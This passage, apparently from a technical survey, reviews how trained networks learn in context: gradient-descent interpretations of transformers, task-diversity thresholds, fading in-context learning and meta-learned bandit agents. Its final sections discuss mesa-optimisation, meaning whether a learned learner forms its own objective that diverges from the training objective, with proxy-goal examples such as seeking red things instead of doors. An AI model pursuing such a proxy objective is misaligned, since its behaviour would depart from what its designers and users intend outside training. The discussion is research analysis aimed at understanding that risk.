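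They do not claim that transformers run Newton's method in particular. BFGS, another method that builds up information about curvature, also progressed at a similar rate to the transformer's layers. In a footnote they mention that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that imitates Newton's method and converges as fast. This makes the contrast with von Oswald and colleagues less clear, because their GD++ also corrects for curvature, by transforming the inputs at every layer. Both groups agree that deep transformers do better than plain gradient descent on regression, and their disagreement is partly about what to call the improvement.

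The inner learner also depends on the architecture. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same problems, and its errors were much larger. It also fitted recent examples better than early ones, as a learner does when it takes one gradient step per example. They suspect that the LSTM learns this way because its memory is limited, whereas a transformer can attend to every example. The same task distribution and meta-objective therefore produced two different inner learners, so knowing only those two things would not have been enough to predict which one would appear.

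### Softmax attention and kernels

Fu and colleagues used softmax attention but described the network only by its answers at each layer. Dragutinović and colleagues studied what a single softmax layer computes on a classification task. In each prompt, they scattered a few hidden class centres over a sphere and gave every example the label of the nearest centre. They constructed weights that make a layer perform one gradient step, first for linear attention and then for softmax, and compared these layers with trained ones.

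Starting from zero weights, a classifier gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. Its error on an example is then the difference between $1/C$ and the correct label, and the constant $1/C$ cancels when the final scores become probabilities. One step of gradient descent therefore predicts

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, k(x_i, x)\Big)$$

where $y_i$ marks the class of example $i$ and $k$ measures its similarity to the query. For linear attention, $k$ is the plain product of the two inputs. For softmax attention, it is a bell-shaped function of the distance between them, so the step takes place in a space of curved functions instead of straight lines. This helps to explain an earlier puzzle, since a single softmax head had failed to match a gradient step on a linear model.

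In effect, the layer adds up the examples' labels, weighted by attention. Suppose three examples receive attention of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the layer multiplies the totals by 5. If the first two examples belong to class A and the third to class B, class A gets a score of 4 and class B a score of 1, which gives A a probability of 95%. The calculation doesn't depend on how wrong the layer was about each example, because its predictions at the first step were equally uncertain for all of them. The errors would carry information beyond the labels only at a second step.

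Softmax also divides by the total similarity, which Dragutinović and colleagues describe as a learning rate that adapts to the context. The rate is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. The algebra is correct, but like the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, this description uses a looser sense of gradient descent, because a learner that fits a model before it sees the query cannot use the query to set its learning rate. Describing the computation as kernel smoothing avoids this problem.

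Depth could restore the distinction. According to the survey of this literature by Deutch and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that for suitable random functions and matching attention, the optimal transformer performs gradient descent on functions. Each step adds

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,k(x_i, \cdot)$$

to the current function $f$, up to a learning rate. Here the remaining errors $y_i - f(x_i)$ do appear, and after the first step they differ from the labels. A network that ran several such steps would have to keep track of them.

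### An experiment on a large model

An experimenter would look for the remaining errors in a large language model. This would require access to the model's activations and a task that the model cannot simply recognise. The altered sums of Ye and colleagues are a good starting point, because language models can learn them from examples and experimenters have already found some of the components involved.

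An easy first test would mix two rules. If half of the example sums are too high by 1 and half by 3, a learner that fits a single correction by squared error will learn to add 2. It would answer 3+3= with 8, although no example was off by 2. A model that selects a rule should answer 7 or 9, or divide its probability between them. Either answer would be evidence against a squared-error fit. An answer of 8 would not prove that the model takes gradient steps, since a Bayesian learner that expects noisy sums could also give it.

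The decisive part of the experiment would be to intervene on the errors. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first gradient step leaves errors of 1 and 2, which the second step uses to add 1.5 to the prediction. If the experimenter finds the activations that represent these errors and sets them to zero, the second step should add nothing, and if the experimenter doubles them, it should add 3.0. A network that selects a stored skill, retrieves the nearest example or computes an inverse before it uses the answers has no such errors to alter, so it should not respond in this graded way.

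The same intervention would need controls to show that neither random changes of equal size nor the same procedure in an untrained copy of the model has the effect. The prediction should also hold for prompts with unusually large inputs, where a fixed step overshoots and most other methods do not. The experimenter would have to specify the loss and the learning rate beforehand, because a loss chosen to fit the results would repeat the problem with the linear losses above.

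A positive result would establish gradient steps only for the task tested, since the model might handle other prompts differently. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a large model could spread the errors over many components or represent them in a form that the experimenter's decoder misses. Repeating the search in a small transformer with hand-built gradient steps would at least show whether the method can detect them.

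## What learned learners do on tasks unlike their training

The four views are easier to tell apart by their predictions for unfamiliar tasks than by looking for signs of an algorithm inside a network. Suppose a researcher trains a transformer on regression problems that use only $M$ different weight vectors, then gives it examples from a new one.

If the forward pass runs an optimiser, the network should fit examples from a new task about as well as those from the training tasks, provided the inputs have their usual size, because least squares is not limited to the training tasks. If outer training has installed a prior over the $M$ training tasks, the network should predict with some average of their $M$ weight vectors, however many examples of the new task it sees. A network that selects a learned skill should behave in nearly the same way, settling on the training task that fits best.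 If the training criterion leaves a bias, some tendencies should carry over to the new task, such as the amount of shrinkage that suited the training noise, but this view leaves open whether the network can fit tasks outside the $M$.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew $M$ weight vectors, each with eight coordinates, from a normal distribution with variance 1 and kept them fixed throughout outer training. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, picked at random, and contained up to 16 examples, with noise of variance 0.25 added to the answers. The inputs and noise were new in each sequence, so the network could memorise the $M$ vectors but not the sequences.

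The base model had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. That is two million sequences per task when there are 64 tasks, and about 3,900 when there are 32,768.

They compared the network with two ideal learners. Both use the posterior predictive, but with different priors. The memorising predictor has the $M$ trained vectors $w^{(i)}$ as its prior and averages them according to their fit:

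$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $E_i$ is the squared error of trained task $i$ on the examples so far. The generalising predictor has the whole bell curve as its prior, which makes it ridge regression:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

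Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the learner trained only on the weights +1 and −1, a memorising predictor, answered 3.0, while ridge regression answered 5.71. More pairs from the line $y = 2x$ would bring ridge regression's answer closer to 6, but the memorising predictor would still answer 3.0.

The two predictors agree once the trained tasks lie close enough together. A few hundred tasks would be enough in one dimension, but the same number would lie much further apart in eight. By a rough calculation, a typical new vector in eight dimensions has a length of 2.8, and its nearest neighbour is about 2 away among 64 trained vectors and still about 0.9 away among 32,768. A network trained on 32,768 tasks that matches ridge regression on new ones therefore cannot be doing so just because it has seen nearly every task.

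### The task-diversity threshold

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor, close to optimal on the trained tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks it began to beat the memorising predictor on new tasks, and with enough it matched ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also tested points halfway between two trained vectors. There, the network trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising predictor, the one trained on 1,024 tasks fell between the two predictors, and the one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

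This change was gradual. Raventós and colleagues got a sharper result when they trained the network on more sequences per task without adding tasks. As one would expect, this helped the network memorise when there were between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks, and its predictions moved away from ridge regression. With $2^{15}$ tasks or more, the extra training moved its predictions closer to ridge regression. The researchers call the crossing point, between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks, the task-diversity threshold. They found it in the same place whether they enlarged the batches or doubled the number of training steps.

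To test whether the network had simply remembered the trained vectors imprecisely, the researchers replaced each vector in the memorising predictor's prior with a small cloud of nearby vectors, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred predictor. To test whether the network needed more time to memorise, they trained a smaller, four-layer model for up to two million steps. Its threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

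The threshold did depend on other features of outer training. Stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, lowered it, though the networks also predicted less well. Making the small model deeper or wider raised it, while widening the base model had no effect. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32. The memorising predictor would need far more tasks than the network, because the number of trained vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

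Above the threshold, the network's training loss remains higher than that of the memorising predictor, which is the best possible learner for the $M$ tasks. Someone who knew the meta-objective and all the training tasks, and assumed that outer training had reached the optimum, would therefore predict the wrong learner. The derivation of the posterior predictive is still correct about the optimum.

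Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it is not Bayesian for a prior on the $M$ tasks, though it is close to Bayesian for the bell curve that produced them. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, networks above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution. The networks had inferred something about the source of the tasks from a finite sample, which counts against the idea that transformers default to least squares when they cannot memorise.

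### In-context learning that fades

The length of outer training also matters. In small models below the threshold, predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it as training continued. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports the same reversal in a classification task, where the network could label an item either from the examples in its context or from associations stored in its weights (in-weights learning). Chan and colleagues had found training data that strongly encouraged in-context learning, but they stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. With much longer training, in-context learning disappeared as in-weights learning slowly replaced it.

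The training loss kept falling throughout, so a researcher watching only the loss would have seen steady improvement. The context always contained a relevant example, so in-context learning could have solved the training task completely. Surprisingly, outer training still replaced this general method with a specialised one that worked slightly better.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the strategy left after in-context learning fades is a hybrid, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning. The hybrid competes with in-context learning and eventually replaces it, but the two share parts of their circuits. In their setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. They used this finding to identify a setup in which in-context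 learning persists, so fading is not inevitable.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Memorising lowers the training loss, so it is puzzling that networks generalise first, or at all. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading by treating outer training itself as Bayesian inference over two candidates, the memorising predictor and the generalising one. The prior favours whichever is simpler. The training data favour whichever predicts them better, and this evidence grows as training continues. After $N$ training steps, the log odds of memorising against generalising are

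$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K$$

The first term measures fit. $\Delta L$ is the extra loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks. The exponent $1-\alpha$ allows for the fact that a network extracts less from each additional sequence than an ideal Bayesian learner would, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. The second term measures complexity:

$$\Delta K = \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

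Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each $K$ as the compressed size of the predictor's code and any data it needs. The memorising predictor needs the list of trained tasks, so its $K$ grows with $M$. The exponent $\beta$ describes how heavily a given network penalises complexity. The network's output should then be a mixture of the two predictors' outputs, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one.

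In a constructed example, let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, $\Delta L = 0.1$ and $\Delta K = 20$. After 10,000 steps, $\eta$ is 100 × 0.1 − 20 = −10, and the network generalises almost perfectly. The odds are even after 40,000 steps, and after 90,000 the network has memorised. Suppose that adding tasks doubles $\Delta K$ to 40 and halves $\Delta L$ to 0.05, because the trained tasks cover more of the space and memorising them gains less. The odds then become even only after 640,000 steps, sixteen times as many. An experimenter who stopped at 100,000 steps would see generalisation fade in the first case and appear permanent in the second.

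Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. They varied the length of training and several other settings, and for each setting they trained 11 networks on different numbers of tasks. Without using the networks' weights, they fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to some of the results and predicted the rest. In regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. Its rank correlation with the networks' predictions was 0.97 in the urn task, and its rate of agreement with them was 0.92 in classification.

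Wider networks had a smaller fitted $\beta$ and memorised more, which fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging a small model raised its threshold. Weight decay could plausibly have the opposite effect by adding a penalty on complexity.

The account has some limits as a tool for prediction. In a new setting, a researcher has to supply the two candidate predictors and train several networks to find the three numbers. Compressed file size is also a crude measure of how simple a predictor is for a transformer. In three of the classification settings, it did not account for a strong bias towards memorising a few items, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalising predictor's size by five. They tested the formula mainly on new sequences from the trained tasks, and they list new tasks as future work.

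Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only become more like ridge regression. In their own runs, such networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor. Suppose, for example, that the two predictors are 0.7 apart, and that a network's distance to ridge regression falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while its distance to the memorising predictor falls from 0.8 to 0.6. On a scale from 0 for generalising to 1 for memorising, the network's relative position then rises from 0.14 to 0.21. They expect the network eventually to turn away from ridge regression, although perhaps only after a very long time. Their measurements support the slow drift towards memorising, but the later reversal is an extrapolation for networks with many tasks. The reversal may also not happen if a network has no room to store all the tasks, a possibility their formula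 leaves out.

### Races between circuits and limits of capacity

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of such a limit. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of transition probabilities.

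A network can generalise to new chains in two ways. After the sequence A B A C A B A, it can predict from overall frequencies, which make A most likely, or from what has followed A so far, which gives B a probability of two thirds and C one third. It can also memorise, by working out which training chain produced the sequence and using the table it stored for that chain. Memorising needs a shorter context but fails on new chains.

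The researchers traced the circuits behind each strategy. The better generalising strategy used an induction head. The memorising network encoded each pair of neighbouring states, averaged the codes over the sequence into a single task vector, and decoded this vector into a transition table. When the researchers replaced the task vector from one chain's sequence with the vector from another's, the network made predictions using the second chain's table. This behaviour matches the skill-selection view, in a network small enough to trace from end to end.

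With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised without ever forming the induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the gradient, and the other stops developing. To test this, they slowed the learning of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold number of chains. They also gave the network the identity of each chain, which sped up memorising and raised the threshold tenfold.

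At 94 chains, 64 networks were trained on the same task distribution from different random seeds. Some formed the induction head early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Near the threshold, then, the task distribution, meta-objective and architecture together did not determine which learner appeared.

Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, networks generalised first and memorised later. The delay grew steeply as the number of chains approached the upper limit, in proportion to

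$$\frac{1}{(7000 - K)^2}$$

where $K$ is now the number of chains. The delay at 6,000 chains would be 16 times that at 3,000. Above the limit, networks should generalise indefinitely. Nobody can watch a network for an unlimited time, so the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. A second method, based on the fraction of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

Gibson and colleagues think the upper limit reflects how many tables a network can store and retrieve. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the task vector lowered the limit tenfold. If regression works similarly, fading occurs at moderate numbers of tasks, as Wurgaft and colleagues claim, and stops at some higher number, as Raventós and colleagues claim. No one has located two such limits in the regression experiments.

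In the simplified model, the memorising circuit could also generalise. When the task vector had about 100 dimensions, enough for a full ten-by-ten table, and the network trained on many chains, it read the transition frequencies from the context without an induction head. Success on new tasks therefore does not show which circuit the network used.

### The order in which inner learners acquire structure

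Prompts are often short, so a user may depend on a learner that has only partly learned a task. What it learns first can matter as much as what it would eventually learn. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared LSTMs that had learned to learn with networks that learned a single task by ordinary gradient training.

In linear regression, the weight matrix can be split into components, each with its own strength. Rabinowitz measured how much of each component a learner had acquired at each moment. In nonlinear regression the components were waves of five frequencies, and in a bandit task there were five contexts, each with its own correct action. The table compares how long the learners took on hard components relative to easy ones.

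| Comparison | Ordinary training | Inner learner |
|---|---|---|
| Component 50 times weaker | 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| Fifth frequency against the first | 6.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Last context learned against the first | About 400 times | 4.3 times |

Ordinary training learned the components one after another, while the inner learner picked them up nearly all at once. An LSTM trained on a single linear task showed the usual staggered order, so the architecture did not cause the difference. Bayesian learners with the right prior, exact in linear regression and approximate in nonlinear regression, also learned all the components together. A noiseless problem such as $y = 5a + 0.1b$ shows why. Two different examples give two equations, which determine the large and small coefficients at the same time.

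Rabinowitz's finding shows that an inner learner need not resemble the procedure that trained it, but it leaves open whether that learner takes gradient steps on a simple model in its forward pass. The staggered order in linear regression comes from networks with two or more layers, where each layer's learning depends on how far the others have got. Gradient descent on a single-layer model does not produce this order when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, one average step moves the two coefficients above to 0.5 and 0.01, each a tenth of the way to its target.

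Rabinowitz also tested the inner learners on tasks outside their training range. When a component was stronger than about 95% of those in outer training, the LSTM learned only part of it, and the shortfall grew with the component's strength. It had no difficulty with components weaker than those in training. When he rescaled the training tasks, the strength at which the LSTM began to fail shifted accordingly. The likely cause, as Rabinowitz suggests, is that the LSTM's units saturate when outputs become too large. The bell-curve prior is a less likely explanation, because an exact Bayesian learner with that prior would not have failed in this way. The noise was so small that a few examples would have outweighed the prior.

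The nonlinear learner failed more completely. After outer training only on waves of the third to fifth frequencies, it did not fit any other frequency, as expected of a learner whose prior gave the others zero probability. A user could not have predicted either failure from good results on familiar tasks, and more examples would not have fixed them.

The order of learning also changed during outer training. Early in the nonlinear and bandit experiments, the inner learner was still staggered, as in ordinary training. Early in linear regression, it was staggered the opposite way, estimating the weak components better than the strong ones. How a half-trained inner learner behaves is therefore a poor guide to how the finished one will behave.

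### What would show this in language models

These experiments all used small networks and invented tasks. Raventós and colleagues leave open how their threshold applies to language, partly because it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. Learned optimisers can transfer well from a handful of tiny training tasks, which suggests that counting tasks alone would not be enough.

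Some findings on language models are consistent with this. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training. The models that Ye and colleagues tested learned off-by-one addition, while Gemma-2 mostly failed at addition in base 8. But these tests used models that were already trained. Without varying the outer training, we can't tell whether more examples of unusual arithmetic, or more kinds of it, would have enabled Gemma-2 to add in base 8.

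Experimenters could test this directly by training language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a family of tasks they control. For instance, they could invent codes that pair each of the 26 letters with a made-up symbol. They would vary the number of codes from a few dozen to several million while keeping the total amount of code text fixed. Each prompt would contain some pairs from one code followed by another letter, and the model would have to produce that letter's symbol.

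This design distinguishes the two predictors on both trained and new codes. With 1,000 trained codes, three or four pairs are usually enough to identify the code, so a memorising model could give the symbol for a letter that is not in the prompt. A generalising model could only repeat pairs from the prompt, but it could do so even for new codes. If there is a threshold like the one in regression, further training would harm performance on new codes when the number of trained codes is below it and help when the number is above it. If fading occurs, performance on new codes would rise and later fall across saved checkpoints.

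Training on ordinary text complicates the test because models already learn from it to copy from context. The generalising circuit would have a head start in the race that Gibson and colleagues describe, and the threshold might be very low or absent. The experimenters would need to train some models on the codes alone for comparison, and to add a second family of tasks that copying cannot solve, such as weighted sums of several digits with different weights for each task. Every combination of number of tasks, model size and random seed requires a separate training run, so the first experiments would have to use small models. Repeating them at several sizes would show whether the threshold rises with capacity, as it did in the small regression models, or levels off.

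## Does a learned learner have an objective of its own?

An agent that does badly on an unfamiliar task may have the wrong prior, or it may be pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded. It is hard to tell which from the agent's behaviour alone. Much of the argument about this difference has centred on one small recurrent network that DeepMind trained with reinforcement learning on a simple gambling task.

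### An agent that learns with frozen weights

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, with colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes an LSTM agent that plays a two-armed bandit, a pair of levers that each give a reward with some probability. The probabilities change from one episode to the next, so the agent has to discover them each time. At every step it receives its previous action and the reward that followed, and it outputs the next action. Outer training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. When the researchers froze the weights and presented new bandits, the agent tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the two probabilities were close.

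An earlier paper gives more detail on the training. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used 20,000 training episodes of 100 pulls each and measured performance by regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse lever:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\big)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payment of the better lever and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the lever pulled at step $t$. With payment probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, every pull of the worse lever adds 0.5 to the regret. The agent had less regret than two standard hand-written methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than Gittins indices, the Bayes-optimal method for this problem. These results come from the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run was probably worse.

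The inner learner also adapts far faster than the outer training procedure could change its weights. In a 2018 experiment, the levers' reward probabilities were stable in some periods and fluctuated in others. The researchers estimated the agent's learning rate, the fraction by which its estimate of a lever's value moves towards the latest outcome. This rate rose when the probabilities fluctuated, as it does in people, and about 37% of the LSTM's units tracked how unstable the probabilities were. The inner rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer learning rate of 0.00005. The ratio between them has no exact meaning, because the two rates apply to different quantities.

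The agent also exploited regularities among its training tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on bandits whose two probabilities always added up to one, it found the better lever sooner. Exploiting a regularity like this can take little computation. Suppose one lever pays 75% of the time and the other 25%. A win on the left lever triples the odds that it is the better one, and a loss divides them by three. Pulling the right lever is equally informative, so the agent never has to try a lever just to learn about it. It can play optimally by keeping a single count, adding one for a win on the left or a loss on the right and subtracting one in the opposite cases. It pulls the left lever unless the count is negative.

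Matthew Botvinick, the senior researcher on both papers, reads these results as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. On his account, this happens whenever a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the weights of a system with memory on a series of related tasks. The 2018 paper proposes that the brain meets these conditions. Dopamine would slowly train the connections of the prefrontal cortex, whose activity would then run a second, faster learning algorithm. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites later support from Hattori and colleagues, who studied a task in which the rewarded choice occasionally switches. Learning across sessions depended on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on recurrent activity there.

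### What a dependence on history shows

In 2020, several AI safety researchers took the bandit agent as evidence that mesa-optimisation was likely and hard to avoid. Rohin Shah replied that it was almost no evidence. An agent that cannot see which lever is better has to rely on past results, so any good policy depends on history. Shah compared the agent to a network that plays Pong and looks at where the ball is before moving. Anyone who worked out the best policy for the bandits would have predicted the agent's behaviour.

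Shah accepted that the agent learns in its activations, and thought it reasonable to describe it both as conditioning on observations and as having a learning algorithm separate from the outer one. He objected to the inference that the weights encode a search. The policy with a single count supports his objection, because it adapts as well as any policy can, yet does not compare plans or represent a score. The Bayes-optimality results of Mikulik and colleagues also give little support to the inference, since an agent can track the right statistics and still choose by a very simple rule.

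Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, explained why we should expect such agents. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it and received the reward. If acting well in an episode requires learning during that episode, the model itself has to do the learning.

One critic objected that the outer algorithm could update the weights after every pull. The agent's memory between pulls could then be stored as weight changes, so Hubinger's argument would cover only learning within a single step. Hubinger gave language modelling as an example of such learning, because a model must work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do before it can predict the next word. The critic agreed, but pointed out that such learning need not involve an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm. He preferred a more practical explanation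 for the bandit agent, which is that activations can move directly from one count to another, while gradient steps are a clumsy way to keep a count.

That explanation seems right for the bandits, and it fits the large gap between the inner and outer learning rates. Hubinger regarded his argument and Shah's as the same point. Both explain why training produces an agent that adapts, without implying that the agent has an objective.

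### Search, control and good conditional models

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, tried to identify what else would be needed. He distinguished search from control. A search process generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best, so it can reject a bad plan without carrying it out. A controller, such as a thermostat, acts directly and corrects itself as it goes. The policy with a single count is a controller. A searching agent would pull the same levers on the bandits above, but it could choose them by listing possible sequences of pulls, computing the expected payment from each and starting the best one.

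Demski still found a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm more worrying than a thermostat, because it might adapt to new situations in unexpected ways. But he wasn't sure the bandit agent had such an algorithm. His second distinction was between a general learning algorithm and a very good conditional model, and he illustrated it with a series of imaginary climates.

In the first climate, most days are sunny and rain always lasts exactly two days. A system that predicts the second rainy day has learned a fact about the weather. In the next climate, the chance of rain is 20% after a sunny day and 60% after a rainy one. A frozen model that has seen one wet day predicts rain much better than before, and someone could call this learning from a single example. If the chance then rises to 70% after two wet days and 80% after three, the model seems to keep improving with practice. In the last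 climate, the rules themselves drift, so wet and dry days sometimes alternate, sometimes follow a repeating pattern, and sometimes come in streaks that become more likely to end as they get longer. A model that predicts this climate well has to adapt to so many patterns that it begins to look like a general-purpose learner.

A new agent does not have to appear inside the model at any point in the series. Demski thought that general adaptation might eventually be easier to learn than every specific pattern. He leaned towards thinking the distinction was meaningful, but admitted he had no idea which side the bandit agent fell on. A commenter suggested that the difference was more like that between warm and hot water than between water and ice. Demski had also asked why people saw inner optimisation in the bandit agent but seldom in GPT-3, which also improves while its weights are frozen. He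 suspected this was only because reinforcement learning sounds more like pursuing goals than text prediction does.

Unfamiliar tasks can show where a learner falls on the scale. For example, the agent with a single count might face a left lever that pays 60% of the time and a right lever that pays 90%. In training, a lever that paid more often than not was always the better one. The agent starts on the left, and in at least a third of episodes its count never becomes negative, so it never tries the right lever. A general bandit algorithm would try both. The agent's policy fits a world in which the two probabilities always add up to one. That assumption fully explains the mistake, although an observer might conclude that the agent prefers the left lever or does not care about the extra reward. Poor results on new tasks are therefore weak evidence of a different objective unless the experimenter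 can rule out a wrong prior.

### Why an inner objective might differ

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that if training produces an inner objective, it need not match the outer one. Outer training scores only a model's outputs, so two models with different objectives get the same score if their outputs agree on the training tasks.

One of their examples is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in these mazes. They behave differently only when a maze has blue doors and red objects that are not doors. In another example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else can turn the lamp on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight. Here the training data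 do show that the reward depends on the lamp, because it arrives when the lamp turns on and not when the button is pressed. But outer training selects agents by their behaviour, so this information need not affect which objective they end up with.

They also give reasons why training might favour a substitute, or proxy, over the real objective. A proxy can save computation. If evolution had given a child the single aim of spreading its genes, the child would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. An innate dislike of pain makes this calculation unnecessary. A proxy can also be simpler to represent, especially if it refers to something in the agent's input. Demski suggested a related reason for the bandit setting, where an inner learner might benefit from its own, more frequent measure of success when rewards are rare.

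How likely this is depends on whether there is an inner objective to begin with. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that varied tasks favour inner optimisation. Training has a total amount of optimisation $P$ to spend, and there are $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Building a model that can do $x$ units of optimisation for itself costs $f(x)$. Each situation then receives

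$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training effort that isn't spent on making the model adapt at run time has to be divided among all the situations, while the model can apply all of its own effort to the one it faces. The more situations there are, the more training effort should go into run-time adaptation. This is a plausible argument that varied tasks favour such adaptation. It is a weaker argument for an explicit inner objective, because optimisation here means narrowing down the possible policies, and a simple count of wins and losses does that too.

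The argument for divergence has a similar limit. It shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with a different objective, but not how often such an objective will form. Hubinger and colleagues point out that there may be many more proxies than correct objectives, but this doesn't settle how likely a proxy is, because training doesn't pick among them at random.

### A network that learns from the wrong pairs

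The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on sequences are a small, clear case for checking this, because the researchers had good evidence of what the networks fitted internally. The first layer joined neighbouring states into pairs, and the later layers behaved much like least squares on those pairs.

The researchers then gave the frozen networks ordinary regression problems, in which inputs and labels alternate. A label has no connection with the next input, but the first layer joins them all the same. The following calculation is an illustration. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with the query 3 become the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. A learner that joins every two neighbours gets four pairs:

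| Pair | Origin | Product | Input squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | Input to its label | 2 | 1 |
| 2 → 2 | Label to next input | 4 | 4 |
| 2 → 4 | Input to its label | 8 | 4 |
| 4 → 3 | Label to query | 12 | 16 |

The least-squares weight is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares, which is 26/25, or 1.04. This weight therefore predicts 3.12 for the query, but the correct answer is 6.

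A longer prompt need not remove the error. In the regression test of von Oswald and colleagues, the inputs were independent draws centred on zero, and an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of a vector, turned each input into its label. Least squares on all neighbouring pairs would include the wrong pairs, which match a label with the next input. With many examples, the products from the wrong pairs cancel out, but those pairs still double the sum of squares, so the prediction would approach half the right answer.

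The transformers' error fell as the prompt grew, but not as far as it could have with correct pairing. It also rose briefly at the start. Other researchers had seen this early rise in language models, and von Oswald and colleagues also found it when they ran plain least squares on the same overlapping pairs. They conclude that the pairing is one cause of the early rise.

The network competently reduces the error it learned to reduce, but the result is not what the user wants. One could call this an inherited objective, although the inner loss closely matches the outer one, since both score the prediction of each element from the one before it. The mismatch is between the training sequences, where a single rule governs every step, and the prompt, where the rule holds only at every other step. A Bayesian learner with the training sequences as its prior would make the same kind of error.

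An inherited data format seems the better description. Von Oswald and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and tuned one extra token, which they placed between examples. Accuracy improved considerably, and a tuned token at the start of the prompt seemed to help further with the first few examples. The token between examples probably does more than mark a gap. If it simply counted as 0 in the illustration, the sequence would be 1, 2, 0, 2, 4, 0, 3. The labels would still act as inputs, now with 0 as their target, so the weight would be 10/25 and the prediction would drop to 1.2.

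An experimenter could get a firmer answer by stopping the first layer from joining labels to the inputs that follow them. Only the correct pairs would remain, and least squares would give 10/5 = 2 and a prediction of 6. If the later layers produced that answer with their weights unchanged, the fault would lie entirely in how the network assembles its data. Still, the two descriptions are not completely separate, because the choice of pairs helps define the loss, and knowing only that the network minimised squared error would not be enough to predict 3.12.

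### Separating reward from what accompanied it

The bandit agent receives its reward as a number in its input. During training, the same reward also drives the changes to its weights, so the number always matches the actual reward. To find out what the frozen agent pursues, an experimenter has to make the number differ from the actual reward.

Suppose that in every training episode one lever pays and the other does not. Each payment sets the number to 1 and also lights a lamp. Both signals identify the good lever equally well, so the agent may have come to rely on either, just as the maze agent may seek doors or red things. Once the weights are frozen, the experimenter can change the arrangement:

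| Change | Choice of an agent that follows the number | Choice of an agent that follows the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp moves to the unpaid lever | The paid lever | The unpaid lever |
| The number is 0 after payments and 1 otherwise | The unpaid lever | The paid lever |
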